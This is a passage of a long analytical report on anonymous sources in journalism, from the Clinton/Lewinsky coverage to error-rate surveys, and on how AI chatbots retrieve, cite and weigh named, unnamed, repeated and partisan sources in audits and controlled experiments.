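In January 1998, American news outlets reported that independent counsel Kenneth Starr was investigating whether President Bill Clinton had lied under oath about an affair with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern, and had pressed her to lie too. Much of the coverage relied on unnamed sources, and the White House accused reporters of spreading false leaks. After the House of Representatives published Starr's report that September, the Committee of Concerned Journalists compared the coverage with the report and its supporting evidence. The Project for Excellence in Journalism's *The Clinton/Lewinsky Story* presents the results.

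The committee examined six parts of the story and found that reporters had invented none of the main ones. The most accurate reports kept to describing a physical object or what a witness had told investigators. In February, for instance, The New York Times cited lawyers familiar with the testimony of Betty Currie, Clinton's secretary. It reported that Clinton had led her through an account of his relationship with Lewinsky, and that she had collected gifts he had given Lewinsky. The evidence supported this report. But NBC's morning programme soon said Clinton was "coaching" Currie, which added an accusation to the description. Starr later argued for that interpretation but conceded that there were others.

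Reporters had more serious trouble interpreting a document known as the "talking points". Lewinsky had given it to Linda Tripp, a colleague who was secretly taping their conversations, and it suggested what Tripp might say in a sworn statement. The document was real, but for months major outlets passed on investigators' suspicion that someone close to the president had written it, which would have been strong evidence of a crime. Lewinsky eventually testified that she had written it herself, perhaps with some ideas from Tripp, and Starr devoted only one paragraph and a footnote of his report to it.

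Second-hand accounts did badly too. Several outlets reported that Lewinsky could be heard on tape saying that Vernon Jordan, a friend of Clinton's, had told her to lie. That claim had passed from Jordan to Lewinsky, then to Tripp's recorder, then to a source who described the tape to a reporter. In the closest passage in the transcript, Lewinsky says that Jordan had shown her "there's no way to get caught in perjury in a situation like this". She later testified that she had been lying to Tripp and that nobody had told her to lie. Newsweek, whose reporters had listened to one of the tapes, wrote at the time that that tape contained no clear evidence either way.

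The worst failure involved reports of eyewitnesses. ABC, citing several sources, reported that someone had caught Clinton and Lewinsky in an intimate encounter, and two New York tabloids ran "Caught in the act" on their front pages. The Dallas Morning News published a similar story on its website and withdrew it within hours, and The Wall Street Journal retracted one about a White House steward. Starr's evidence did not establish that there was an eyewitness. It did include testimony from a Secret Service officer that a colleague had told him of discovering the two together, which the colleague denied. Some of the press's sources may therefore have been honestly repeating a story that was circulating in the White House.

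ABC had several sources for the eyewitness story, which failed, and only one for its report about Lewinsky's dress, which proved correct. As with the conflicting accounts of the boat strike, the number of sources was little help to readers who couldn't tell how each source got its information.

The last of the six threads, a supposed affair with a second intern, had almost no sources. It circulated mainly among television commentators and an internet gossip columnist, and the committee found no evidence for it.

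The committee checked coverage of a single scandal and chose threads that mattered to the case, so its findings don't give a general accuracy rate. Starr's report is also an imperfect standard for judging the leaks. Many of them seem to have come from people close to the investigation, so it isn't surprising that some matched the investigators' own report. A claim missing from the report isn't necessarily false, either. The case of the dress is stronger because a laboratory test settled it.

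A companion study, the Project for Excellence in Journalism's *The Clinton Crisis and the Press*, found that 59% of anonymously sourced statements described the source no more informatively than "sources said" or "sources familiar with" the matter. Only 17% gave any hint of whose side the source was on. But how fully a story described its source was not a reliable guide to its accuracy. The Washington Post published details of Clinton's sworn testimony without telling readers anything about where they came from, not even whether the source was a person or a document. The story was so detailed that few doubted it, and nobody seriously challenged it. Similarly, in the merger study, a specific price was a good sign that a report was accurate, even though the source was usually unnamed.

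### How people stopped believing an accurate story

On 23 January 1998, two days after the scandal broke, ABC reported, citing one unnamed source, that Monica Lewinsky had said she was keeping a navy blue dress stained with President Clinton's semen. The Los Angeles Times had the same allegation but didn't publish it because it depended on a taped conversation the paper's reporters hadn't heard.

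Other outlets had reported that Clinton had given Lewinsky a dress as a present. On 24 January The New York Times combined the two stories and described the stained dress as the gift. From then on, many people thought there was only one dress.

Lewinsky's lawyer, William Ginsburg, said on television that he knew of no such dress and assumed she would have had a dirty one cleaned. A few days later CBS reported that the FBI had found no stains on clothes it had taken from Lewinsky's apartment. The stained dress wasn't among them, but commentators treated the result as a refutation of ABC's story. In February Time magazine used the dress as an example of how errors spread through the press. In July the television host Geraldo Rivera told viewers there was "absolutely no possibility" that it existed.

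At the end of that month Lewinsky made a deal with prosecutors and handed the dress over. DNA tests matched the stain to Clinton.

None of the apparent refutations had contradicted ABC's report. The FBI's result disproved a version that other outlets had created by merging two claims, and Ginsburg's remarks were evasive. In February, a reader who went back to ABC's report, which was still unconfirmed, would have had a more accurate idea of the truth than one who relied on the many later articles.

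Some journalists said afterwards that ABC had been lucky. The committee thought this too harsh, since the network may have had good reason to trust its source. But it argued that better sourcing would have made the story harder to distort. The Los Angeles Times's decision looks reasonable too, even though the story it turned down was true.

### Why famous cases don't give a rate

People arguing about anonymous sources tend to rely on a few well-known stories. The critics' most damaging example is probably the coverage of Iraq's supposed weapons programmes. In September 2002 Michael Gordon and Judith Miller reported on the front page of The New York Times that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes, which unnamed American officials believed were for enriching uranium. Vice President Cheney cited the story on television the same day. Iraq had sought the tubes, but for conventional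 rockets, and after the invasion inspectors found no active nuclear programme. In 2004 the Times admitted that its coverage had not been as rigorous as it should have been.

The same paper made two conspicuous mistakes in 2015. In July it wrongly reported that government inspectors had asked for a criminal investigation into Hillary Clinton's use of email. In December it reported that one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, had openly supported violent jihad on social media, but the FBI's director said she had done so in private messages. Both reports had some basis in fact, but the unnamed officials or the reporters got a crucial detail wrong.

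Defenders of anonymous sourcing can cite Watergate, where The Washington Post relied heavily on unnamed sources to connect a burglary to President Nixon's White House. But in October 1972, its reporters wrongly wrote that a former campaign treasurer had told a grand jury that Nixon's chief of staff controlled a secret fund. The chief of staff did control it, but nobody had asked the treasurer about that, so he hadn't told the grand jury.

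Some anonymously sourced reporting on Iraq was right. While the Times was quoting unnamed officials who believed Iraq had the weapons, reporters at the Knight Ridder newspaper group were quoting other unnamed officials who doubted the evidence. Readers couldn't have judged which reports to believe from the anonymity of the sources, though the sources' position and closeness to the intelligence might have helped.

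People remember these stories because they were important and because somebody eventually established the truth. Most anonymously sourced stories are less important, and the truth of most is never established. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 anonymously sourced stories over several years, and ten become notorious mistakes. The error rate was 1% if the other 990 were right, but 31% if another 300 were wrong and nobody noticed. The ten famous cases would be the same either way, so we can't estimate the error rate from them, or from a list of ten famous successes.

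### How often ordinary stories contain errors

Stories with named sources also contain mistakes. Since the 1930s, researchers have sent published local news stories to the people named in them and asked whether anything was wrong. In five major studies, those people found errors in 40% to 60% of the stories.

In *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast (1982) surveyed reporters as well as sources. Sources returned 270 articles from two newspapers in San Jose, California, and said that 47% contained at least one error. Almost two-thirds of the alleged errors were matters of judgement, such as an omission, a misleading emphasis or a disputed quotation. The rest were mostly factual, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name.

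Reporters disputed 78% of the alleged errors in their copy. They accepted nearly half of the alleged factual errors but only 5% of those that involved judgement. Tillinghast concludes that two stories in ten contained a mistake even by the reporters' account, but that seems too high given the study's own numbers. Excluding headlines, sources alleged 200 errors and reporters accepted about 44. Even if each of those was in a different story, only 16% of the 270 stories contained one.

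The true figure is probably between 16% and 47%. Sources may object to a fair story because it doesn't suit them, and reporters have reason not to admit mistakes. Older and more experienced reporters accepted more of the complaints, which suggests some of their younger colleagues were defensive. Only about half of the sources replied, and those with a grievance may have been keener to reply.

These percentages and the merger figures define accuracy differently, so comparing them can't show that named sources are more accurate. In San Jose, a story with a misspelled name counts as an error even if everything important in it is true, while a merger rumour with several wrong details counts as accurate if somebody makes a bid. The surveys also rely on sources to point out mistakes, which is harder for anonymous sources. A named official who finds a misquotation can ask the editor for a correction,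 whereas an unnamed one can complain privately to the reporter but may leave the mistake alone if a public correction would help colleagues work out who had talked.

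## What do AI search products retrieve and cite?

A stated price, the stage of the talks and the reporter's experience all helped predict whether a takeover rumour would come true. A language model can use clues like these only if its search returns a page that contains them. AI companies publish little about how their products choose pages, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who asked chatbots questions and recorded which sites the answers cited.

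### What the companies disclose

ChatGPT ranks search results by "multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information", according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. OpenAI doesn't list the factors there, so it's unclear whether a known publisher or a named author helps a page rank. OpenAI warns that results can be wrong and advises users to check the cited page and use "an authoritative source when accuracy matters". According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, "any public website" can appear in ChatGPT search. Neither page mentions anonymous sources.

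OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). On its own, that value is too broad to determine how a chatbot should describe two unnamed bankers.

A Google spokesperson told NPR in October that the company's AI features are "built on Search ranking systems", which it designs to show high-quality pages and block spam. The statement appears in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). Search engines have long treated links from other websites as one sign of authority. That favours established outlets, but a link doesn't reveal who owns a site.

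ChatGPT doesn't always get its search results from the same supplier. OpenAI acknowledges that it sometimes rewrites a user's question and sends it to other search providers. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* features work by two researchers, Chris Green and Suganthan Mohanadasan. Green ran 1,000 prompts up to ten times each and read labels, hidden from ordinary users, that showed which supplier the results came from. A supplier labelled "Labrador" was the main one in 88% of searches. Mohanadasan thought Labrador covered established publishers and reference sites.

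For 11.6% of Green's prompts, the main supplier changed between runs. The overlap between the two sets of web addresses was 0.273 when the supplier stayed the same and 0.149 when it changed, where 1 means identical sets. Even with the same supplier, asking the same question twice returned largely different pages. Two people who ask whether A is buying B might therefore get answers based on different articles, and an audit that runs each question once records only one of many possible results. *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources* reports that the label has disappeared from ChatGPT's data, so outsiders can no longer repeat Green's test in the same way.

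### Licences, blocks and ratings

Sometimes a chatbot can't use the outlet that did the reporting. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots questions they had written from same-day BBC stories. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers and has threatened legal action over unauthorised copying. Suzgun and colleagues think the differences probably reflect which companies respect those restrictions as much as how well their products search. They also cite an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, which found that the BBC was absent from ChatGPT's answers about UK news. The institute attributed this to licensing agreements, not to the quality of the BBC's journalism.

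So a chatbot may never cite a respected outlet because it can't retrieve the outlet's articles, rather than because it rates them as unreliable. If the newspaper in the takeover example blocks a company's crawler, that company's chatbot has only the eleven reposts to work from. It may still report the talks correctly, but it can describe the newspaper's sources only as well as the reposts do.

On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard (2026), a company whose journalists rate news sites, announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would show its reliability scores next to each source that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. OpenAI and Google haven't built the scores into their products, and the extension adds them after the chatbot has written its answer. In NewsGuard's example, ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension shows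 the agency's score of 15 out of 100.

A score like this covers a whole website, so it would hide gaps between individual reporters, like the one Ahern and Sosyura found between two merger reporters at The Wall Street Journal. The extension covers more than 13,000 sites, but a reader may well find no score for a site created last month.

Ratings can also determine which sites a product searches. NewsGuard's chatbot answers only from the roughly 12,000 sources that the company considers generally reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated. Unlike a block list, which excludes only the sites on it, this allow list excludes every other site, including those NewsGuard hasn't rated.

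In *Where Truth Lies*, Chua (2026) doubts that lists of either kind can keep up now that AI makes new sites so cheap to produce. They also favour old and famous outlets over start-ups, and somebody has to decide who belongs on them. Chua asks whom to consult to find the most authoritative source in Kathmandu, and why anyone else should accept the answer. Still, one clear advantage of an allow list is that an unknown publisher can't get onto it just by formatting its pages to suit a chatbot.

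### How well chatbots answer questions about the day's news

Suzgun and colleagues ran their test for 14 days in February 2026. Each day they took stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. From each day's stories, a language model wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service about specific details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Six chatbots answered the 2,100 questions, giving 12,600 answers.

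The chatbots answered 88% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 95.6%, and the much older GPT-4o mini did worst with 69%. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options in a one-day check, accuracy dropped by about 16 percentage points. That lower accuracy is closer to what someone typing an ordinary question would get. Newer models have since come out, so these scores probably understate what chatbots can do now.

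In 39% of the 1,497 wrong answers, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 33%, it had found a different source on the same subject and answered faithfully from that. For example, one BBC story in Hindi put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language pages put them at 10% to 12%, and the chatbots used the English pages. Suzgun and colleagues counted this as an error because it didn't match the BBC story. Their test shows that the choice of source decided the answer, but it can't show which figure was right. Only 3% of the errors came from misreading a correct source.

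Only 23 errors came from dropping or misapplying a qualifier, such as treating a proposed measure as an enacted one. This is weak evidence that a chatbot would keep the crucial words "in advanced talks" when reporting the takeover story, because the test's multiple-choice questions supplied the wording. The test gives little idea of how often a chatbot drops such words when it writes its own sentences.

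Chatbots did far worse when the question itself contained wrong details. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered the facts in their questions, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the chatbot. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. A person who misremembers the takeover story and asks why A has agreed to pay $45 a share could get a confident explanation of something no newspaper reported.

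In Suzgun and colleagues' test of six chatbots, how often a chatbot cited sources was not a guide to its accuracy. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and ranked third. With only six chatbots, this is weak evidence of any general pattern. The researchers also told every chatbot to cite its sources, so ordinary users may see fewer links.

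### Links without names

Readers who don't click on an answer's links learn where a claim came from only if the text names the source. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) measured how often this happens with Canadian journalism. In late February they asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 recent articles from seven outlets, with web search on. When the questions named only the topic, 52% of answers linked to at least one Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text.

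The second figure counts any Canadian source. The chatbots were less likely to name the outlet that had published the article, doing so in 1% to 16% of answers. This result is more worrying for a claim that depends on an outlet vouching for its unnamed sources, because a reader who doesn't know which outlet it was can't judge how reliable it is.

Yet the answers often contained enough of an outlet's reporting that many people would have little reason to visit its site:

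| Chatbot | Covers the article's distinctive reporting | Links to a Canadian news site | Names the outlet when the user names it and asks for citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81% | 69% | 95% |
| Claude | 72% | 66% | 97% |
| Grok | 59% | 45% | 74% |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 29% | 86% |

Bridgman and Owen argue from the last column that naming sources is technically easy and that companies choose not to make it the default. They are probably right that companies could do more, but in that version of the test the question already contained the outlet's name. The chatbot only had to repeat it, which is easier than working out which of twelve similar articles came first.

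The researchers ran the test through the companies' developer interfaces and used cheaper models, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A smaller check with flagship models showed no significant differences. AI tools also did much of the classifying of answers, and the researchers reviewed the results.

In a separate test with search switched off, Bridgman and Owen asked models about 2,267 Canadian news stories. For stories from before the models' training ended, 74% of responses showed at least partial knowledge of the events, and 92% of those responses gave no source. A model answering from memory has no list of retrieved pages to cite. If it learned about the takeover talks in training, it may have lost the attribution to "two people familiar with the matter".

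### Partisan sites that look like local news

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving twelve partisan sites that imitate local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Its analysts published the results in Politico on 25 September. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer described a cited site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in its text.

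ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8% (17 of 24 answers), and Grok the lowest, at 29.2% (7 of 24). With so few answers per chatbot, the order of those in between could easily change in another test. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had been publishing far more. The prompts involved sites that NewsGuard had picked in advance, so the 48.2% doesn't show how often voters in general would encounter such sites. NewsGuard also sells a product that warns people about unreliable sources, which gives it an interest in finding them. These limitations don't explain the most striking result, which is that the chatbots disclosed a site's politics in only one answer.

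The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, had already reported in August that a group called American Independent Media was behind one of the sites, The Alaska Independent, and that the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind another, The Alaska Navigator. A chatbot that ran a second search for the publisher might have found this report and told the user.

On 22 and 23 October, NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions, most of them about competitive races for the House of Representatives. In 19 of its answers, ChatGPT cited a network of sites whose operators NPR couldn't identify. One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, describes itself as "Reporting on Kalamazoo, southwest Michigan, and the issues shaping lakeshore communities", but all 16 of its stories were about one Democratic candidate, Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT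 listed him first, credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Beacon.

The Beacon is one of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight identified as a group. They all appeared on 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. Many of their articles are written as questions and answers, and every site has a plain-text list of its articles, which most websites lack. The sites also explicitly allow a long list of AI crawlers. One candidate the network promoted told NPR she didn't know who was behind it, and the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee denied any involvement.

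Gemini cited none of the sites, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. Google's ordinary search didn't show any of the sites on its first page either. But earlier in October, VisionHeight had found at least one there, above Ballotpedia, an established election reference site. Google said it had since acted on a policy violation. So Gemini may have avoided the sites partly because Google had already acted against the network. The result still shows that a company can keep such sites out of its answers once it knows about them.

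NPR ran each question only once, but after OpenAI replied to its enquiries, NPR repeated one question five times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time. An OpenAI spokesperson had told NPR that ChatGPT cites a range of sources "so people can explore and make their own judgements". That defence is fair when a reader can look up the publisher, but NPR's reporters had tried and failed to find out who ran the site, so an ordinary voter had little chance of finding out.

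ChatGPT relied on the network most in the smallest races. Another site in the network covered five candidates for city councils in Michigan, and ChatGPT cited it for all five. A search may find few other sources on races like these.

The amount of other material available may also explain why chatbots did better in a test of foreign propaganda that NPR and NewsGuard ran in August. They put 30 questions based on false claims to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots challenged the claims more often than the search engines did. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. An event like that attracts many reporters, so plenty of reliable coverage contradicts the false version, whereas probably nobody had fact-checked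 the Kalamazoo Beacon before NPR did.

### A reference site run by one man

The Washington Post reported on 30 October that chatbots were taking election information from the Ballot Brief, a site that one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, built with AI. In the Post's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers to election questions and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first tended to cite established voter guides from nonprofit groups, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. The Post also found errors on the site that chatbots had repeated in their answers.

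Commentators disagree about the intentions of the Ballot Brief's owner. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, writes that the owner set out to influence what chatbots tell voters. Chua sees no malicious intent, and thinks language models favoured the site because it was well organised and provided citations, whether or not it was reliable. Either way, the Ballot Brief isn't anonymous, since anyone who finds a mistake knows whom to blame, but it has no newsroom where someone else might have caught the mistake first.

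According to Chua, ChatGPT's citations of the site fell steeply after the Post raised the matter, and Copilot's fell after the article appeared, while Claude's increased. It isn't clear what OpenAI or Microsoft changed, or whether they would have changed anything if a reporter hadn't called.

### Unnamed sources and unknown publishers

A false takeover story and a misleading page in the Kalamazoo Beacon could make a chatbot's answer similarly inaccurate, but they go wrong in different ways. The newspaper's editors can question its two sources, so the main danger is that the sources were mistaken or had an agenda and the editors missed it.

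Nobody outside the Beacon's operation knows whether it has any editors. The main problem, though, is that the site covers only one candidate, so ChatGPT's answer could mislead even if every fact on the Beacon were correct. Hidden sources matter less, since most of the network's sites are openly partisan and link to material such as congressional voting records. If the Beacon would have praised McCann's affordability plan whether or not a rival had a more detailed one, its praise has a likelihood ratio of 1 on whether such a rival exists and shouldn't affect the answer. When the Beacon links to a voting record, the chatbot can open the record and cite that instead.

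A system that simply marked down phrases such as "people familiar with the matter" would therefore penalise the newspaper but might not penalise the Beacon. These audits were not controlled experiments, which would be needed to establish how models respond to such phrases.

Sometimes the people behind an anonymous publisher become known only after chatbots have used its material in answers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a supposed American think tank whose website published a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with a byline. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, later wrote that an advertising firm had created the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. A chatbot that used one of the reports before then could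 not have named the site's owner, but it could have told the user that the owner was unknown.

Instead of lists, Chua proposes having an AI system follow the steps of a determined fact-checker. It would check when a site started, who works there, which sites link to it, how it handles corrections and what others have written about it, and would record its reasons. The Beacon would have done badly, since it was five weeks old when NPR ran its test and had no identifiable staff. But much of this information isn't in the article that a search returns. VisionHeight needed registration and certificate records to connect the 37 sites, so a chatbot would have to look beyond the page, which would take time and money. An honest new local paper would also fail the age test, so it could do well only if the system gave more weight to the names of its journalists than to its registration date.

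## How do language models weigh named, unnamed and repeated sources in experiments?

An experiment can isolate the effect of a source's name on a model's answer. The researcher gives the model the same claim several times, changes only the source, and measures how much the answer changes. Tests of commercial chatbots record which pages an answer cites, but they can't separate the effect of the source's name from that of everything else on the page.

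The ideal experiment would give a model three versions of the takeover story, attributing the talks to a named banker, to "two people familiar with the matter" or to nobody. No published experiment seems to do this. The closest ones vary the type of source, the name of the outlet, the source's track record, or the number of times a claim appears.

### Invented facts from invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They invented both the facts and the sources so that they could test how models react to types of source, separately from what the models had learned about particular newspapers or people.

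The experiment used 373 fictional entities, including people, buildings and products, each described in a table. Changing one value at a time produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. One table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. Each table carried the name of a source, which was a government body such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", a newspaper, a private person, or a social media user with a name like @GrantedMortal7505. The model then had to answer a question about Kim's date of birth by choosing A or B.

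Schuster and colleagues didn't count the answers. They read off the probability that the model assigned to each letter, and defined a preference as a change in that probability:

preference = probability of an answer with sources shown − probability of the same answer without sources

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 65% when the 1986 table is credited to the registry and the 1987 table to a social media user. The model's preference for the registry is then 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any bias towards 1986 that is unrelated to the sources.

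Many models also favour an answer because of its position, whether first or second. Schuster and colleagues therefore presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always chose the first answer would show no preference for any source. They also checked that the altered facts were as believable as the originals. When no sources were shown, the models chose the altered version 49% to 54% of the time.

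All 13 models preferred facts with a source to facts marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models overall preferred government sources, then newspapers, then private people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The overall order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or replaced the letters with numbers.

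When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the models gave it a probability below 3% on the pairs without sources, even though nothing in the tables could show which answer was correct.

News articles don't print "No source available" above unattributed claims, so this setup imitates them poorly. When the researchers left those words out in a further test, the preference for sourced facts shrank. Almost all the models still favoured facts from institutions, but crediting a fact to an individual helped with only some models. Schuster and colleagues consider this version less reliable because the prompt doesn't make clear whether a source is missing or just not shown. But the same ambiguity arises in RAG when a retrieved chunk of an article has lost its attribution, so the weaker result is probably the better guide to unattributed claims there.

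The researchers invented the newspapers in the experiment, using common name patterns such as "The [place] Herald", and these names were enough for most models to favour the newspapers over a person. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger stated circulation. This effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same numbers as article IDs, so the models weren't just reacting to big numbers. An anonymous publisher can choose a newspaper-like name and claim any circulation. The Kalamazoo Beacon, the one-candidate site that ChatGPT kept citing before the midterms, would probably have gained some credibility with these models from its name alone.

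### When the weaker source appears twice

Schuster and colleagues next tested whether numbers could beat status. They set one government source against social media users, the sources that the models had ranked highest and lowest, and gave the social media side extra support in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average shift in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 |
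| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 |

Two people who agree usually provide more evidence than one person who repeats himself, but the models responded mainly to how often the table appeared. When it appeared twice, all 13 models chose it over the government's version, even if both copies came from the same user. When it appeared once but was attributed to two users, the models chose the government's version. Most models also favored a repeated table with no source over a single table with a source.

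This is worrying for the takeover story, however copies should be counted. If a search returns the newspaper's report and several of the eleven reposts, the model receives the $40 price several times. Systems that drop duplicates would remove identical copies, but Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that rewrites are harder to catch.

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) also found that a larger group in agreement had more influence on a model, but the group's label, such as "experts" or "friends", mattered more than its size.

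A newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, did much better in a different kind of test and came close to how a careful reader would behave. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used 500 short scenarios in which reports conflict and the origin of each report is stated. Repeating a report shifted the model's answers by only 2.0 percentage points, and having a second speaker pass on the same report shifted them by 5.7 points. When the second speaker's report rested on a separate original observation, the shift was 58.7 points.

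Qwen3.5 is newer than the Qwen2.5 models that Schuster and colleagues used, which may explain some of the difference. The scenarios also stated which reports shared an origin. A site that rewrites the takeover story without crediting the newspaper omits that information, so the result doesn't show that newer models can recognize a repost without being told.

### Trying to cure the repetition effect

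To counter the effect of repetition, Schuster and colleagues added an instruction to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility. It ended with "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama of the 13 models returned to its original ranking of sources.

They then retrained one of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B, with an unchanged copy of it as the teacher. The student copy learned from pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table.

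On prompts without a repeat, the training penalised the student for departing from the teacher's answer probabilities. On prompts with a repeat, it penalised the student four times as heavily for departing from the probabilities the teacher had given without the repeat. In effect, the student learned to answer as if the extra copy weren't there. The researchers didn't have to decide which answers were correct or which sources deserved trust.

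They trained the student on newspapers and private people and tested it on government bodies and social media users. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training worked well:

| Gemma-3-4B (percentage points) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of repetition, government against no source | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Preference for government over no source, without repetition | 29.6 | 21.5 |
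| Effect of repetition, government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Preference for government over social media, without repetition | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The top two rows give the study's headline figures. The treatment cut repetition bias by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference. In the bottom row, the original model barely favoured the government over social media, but that preference nearly tripled after the treatment, which was supposed to leave it unchanged.

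Because the student copies the teacher, it also inherits the teacher's mistakes about which sources to trust. The method may also go too far. Two users named above one table had hardly influenced any of the models, and after training, the model's reaction to two users with separate tables was closer to its reaction to that case. If two newspapers had each found their own sources for the takeover talks, a model should give the second report real weight.

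Schuster and colleagues tested their fix on only one small model. The whole study used English text, forced choices and older models that answered without reasoning first. The researchers deliberately made the conflicting facts equally plausible, whereas a reader may know enough about companies A and B to find a takeover likely or absurd. Private people in the study always had names, so it did not test descriptions like "a person familiar with the matter".

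### Real newspapers and their reputations

With real outlets, a model can also draw on what it has learned about each one. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were credited to different outlets, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured some outlets over others. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly.

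Khan and colleagues then tested the models on real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same news. Most models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often than right-leaning ones. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices followed the names, and right-leaning articles did well under the name of a centrist or left-leaning outlet.

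Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found the same thing in a task closer to RAG. They gave five models 1,340 questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article on the same event, and counted which article the answer cited. Left-leaning outlets received between 52.5% and 55.3% of the citations, depending on the model. Removing the outlets' names narrowed this modest gap, and swapping the names almost completely reversed it. Ordinary search methods showed little or no such bias on the same articles, so the bias seems to arise when the model writes its answer.

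The models identified an outlet's politics far more accurately from its name than from the text of its articles. GPT-4o was right 99.8% of the time when given only the name, but 64% of the time when given the text of an article.

Neither study shows that the models favoured the wrong outlets. Khan and colleagues say that such preferences could help users find good sources. Reputation also matters when an outlet vouches for an unnamed source. Dai and colleagues also reject hiding outlets' names from the model, because it would then find it harder to tell reputable journalism from unverified material. But these models attached the reputation to a label, which anyone can copy.

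The models also weighed the same source differently depending on how it was named. In Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check to other sources 80% of the time when it was given the full name, but only 53% of the time when it was given the handle @apfactcheck. A RAG system that labels a result with only a web address or an account name could therefore produce a different answer from one that includes the outlet's name.

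### Outlets' names in screenshots

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied how vision-language models, which can read web pages as images, react to a newspaper's masthead. They put the names of eight outlets in turn on screenshots of six articles on neutral topics and asked the models, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?"

The masthead strongly affected the answers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the most closely examined model. The model gave "yes" odds of roughly 550 to 1 with The New York Times masthead, but about 100 to 1 against with that of the National Enquirer, a supermarket tabloid. Its ranking of the eight outlets closely followed professional ratings (a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), although eight outlets are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. It made some clear errors, such as rating the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror. The logo alone,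 without any readable name, produced a similar ranking.

Liao and Cao also wrote two versions of each article that stated the same facts, one well sourced and one with warning signs. The outlet's identity affected the model's verdict about 1.8 times as much as this difference in the text. The model still rated a badly sourced article from a respected outlet as credible.

Liao and Cao tested seven models to see which features of a page could override the evidence in the article. The outlet's name, logo and web address could, but a named author, signs of authority within the text and the page layout could not. This hints that a phrase like "according to a person who read the contract" may do less to change a model's judgement than the outlet's name. But the main experiment asked about the news source, not the story. A reader can reasonably consider The New York Times credible and still doubt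 one of its articles, so the result doesn't show whether the models would have accepted the claim.

### Recognising a reliable source and relying on it

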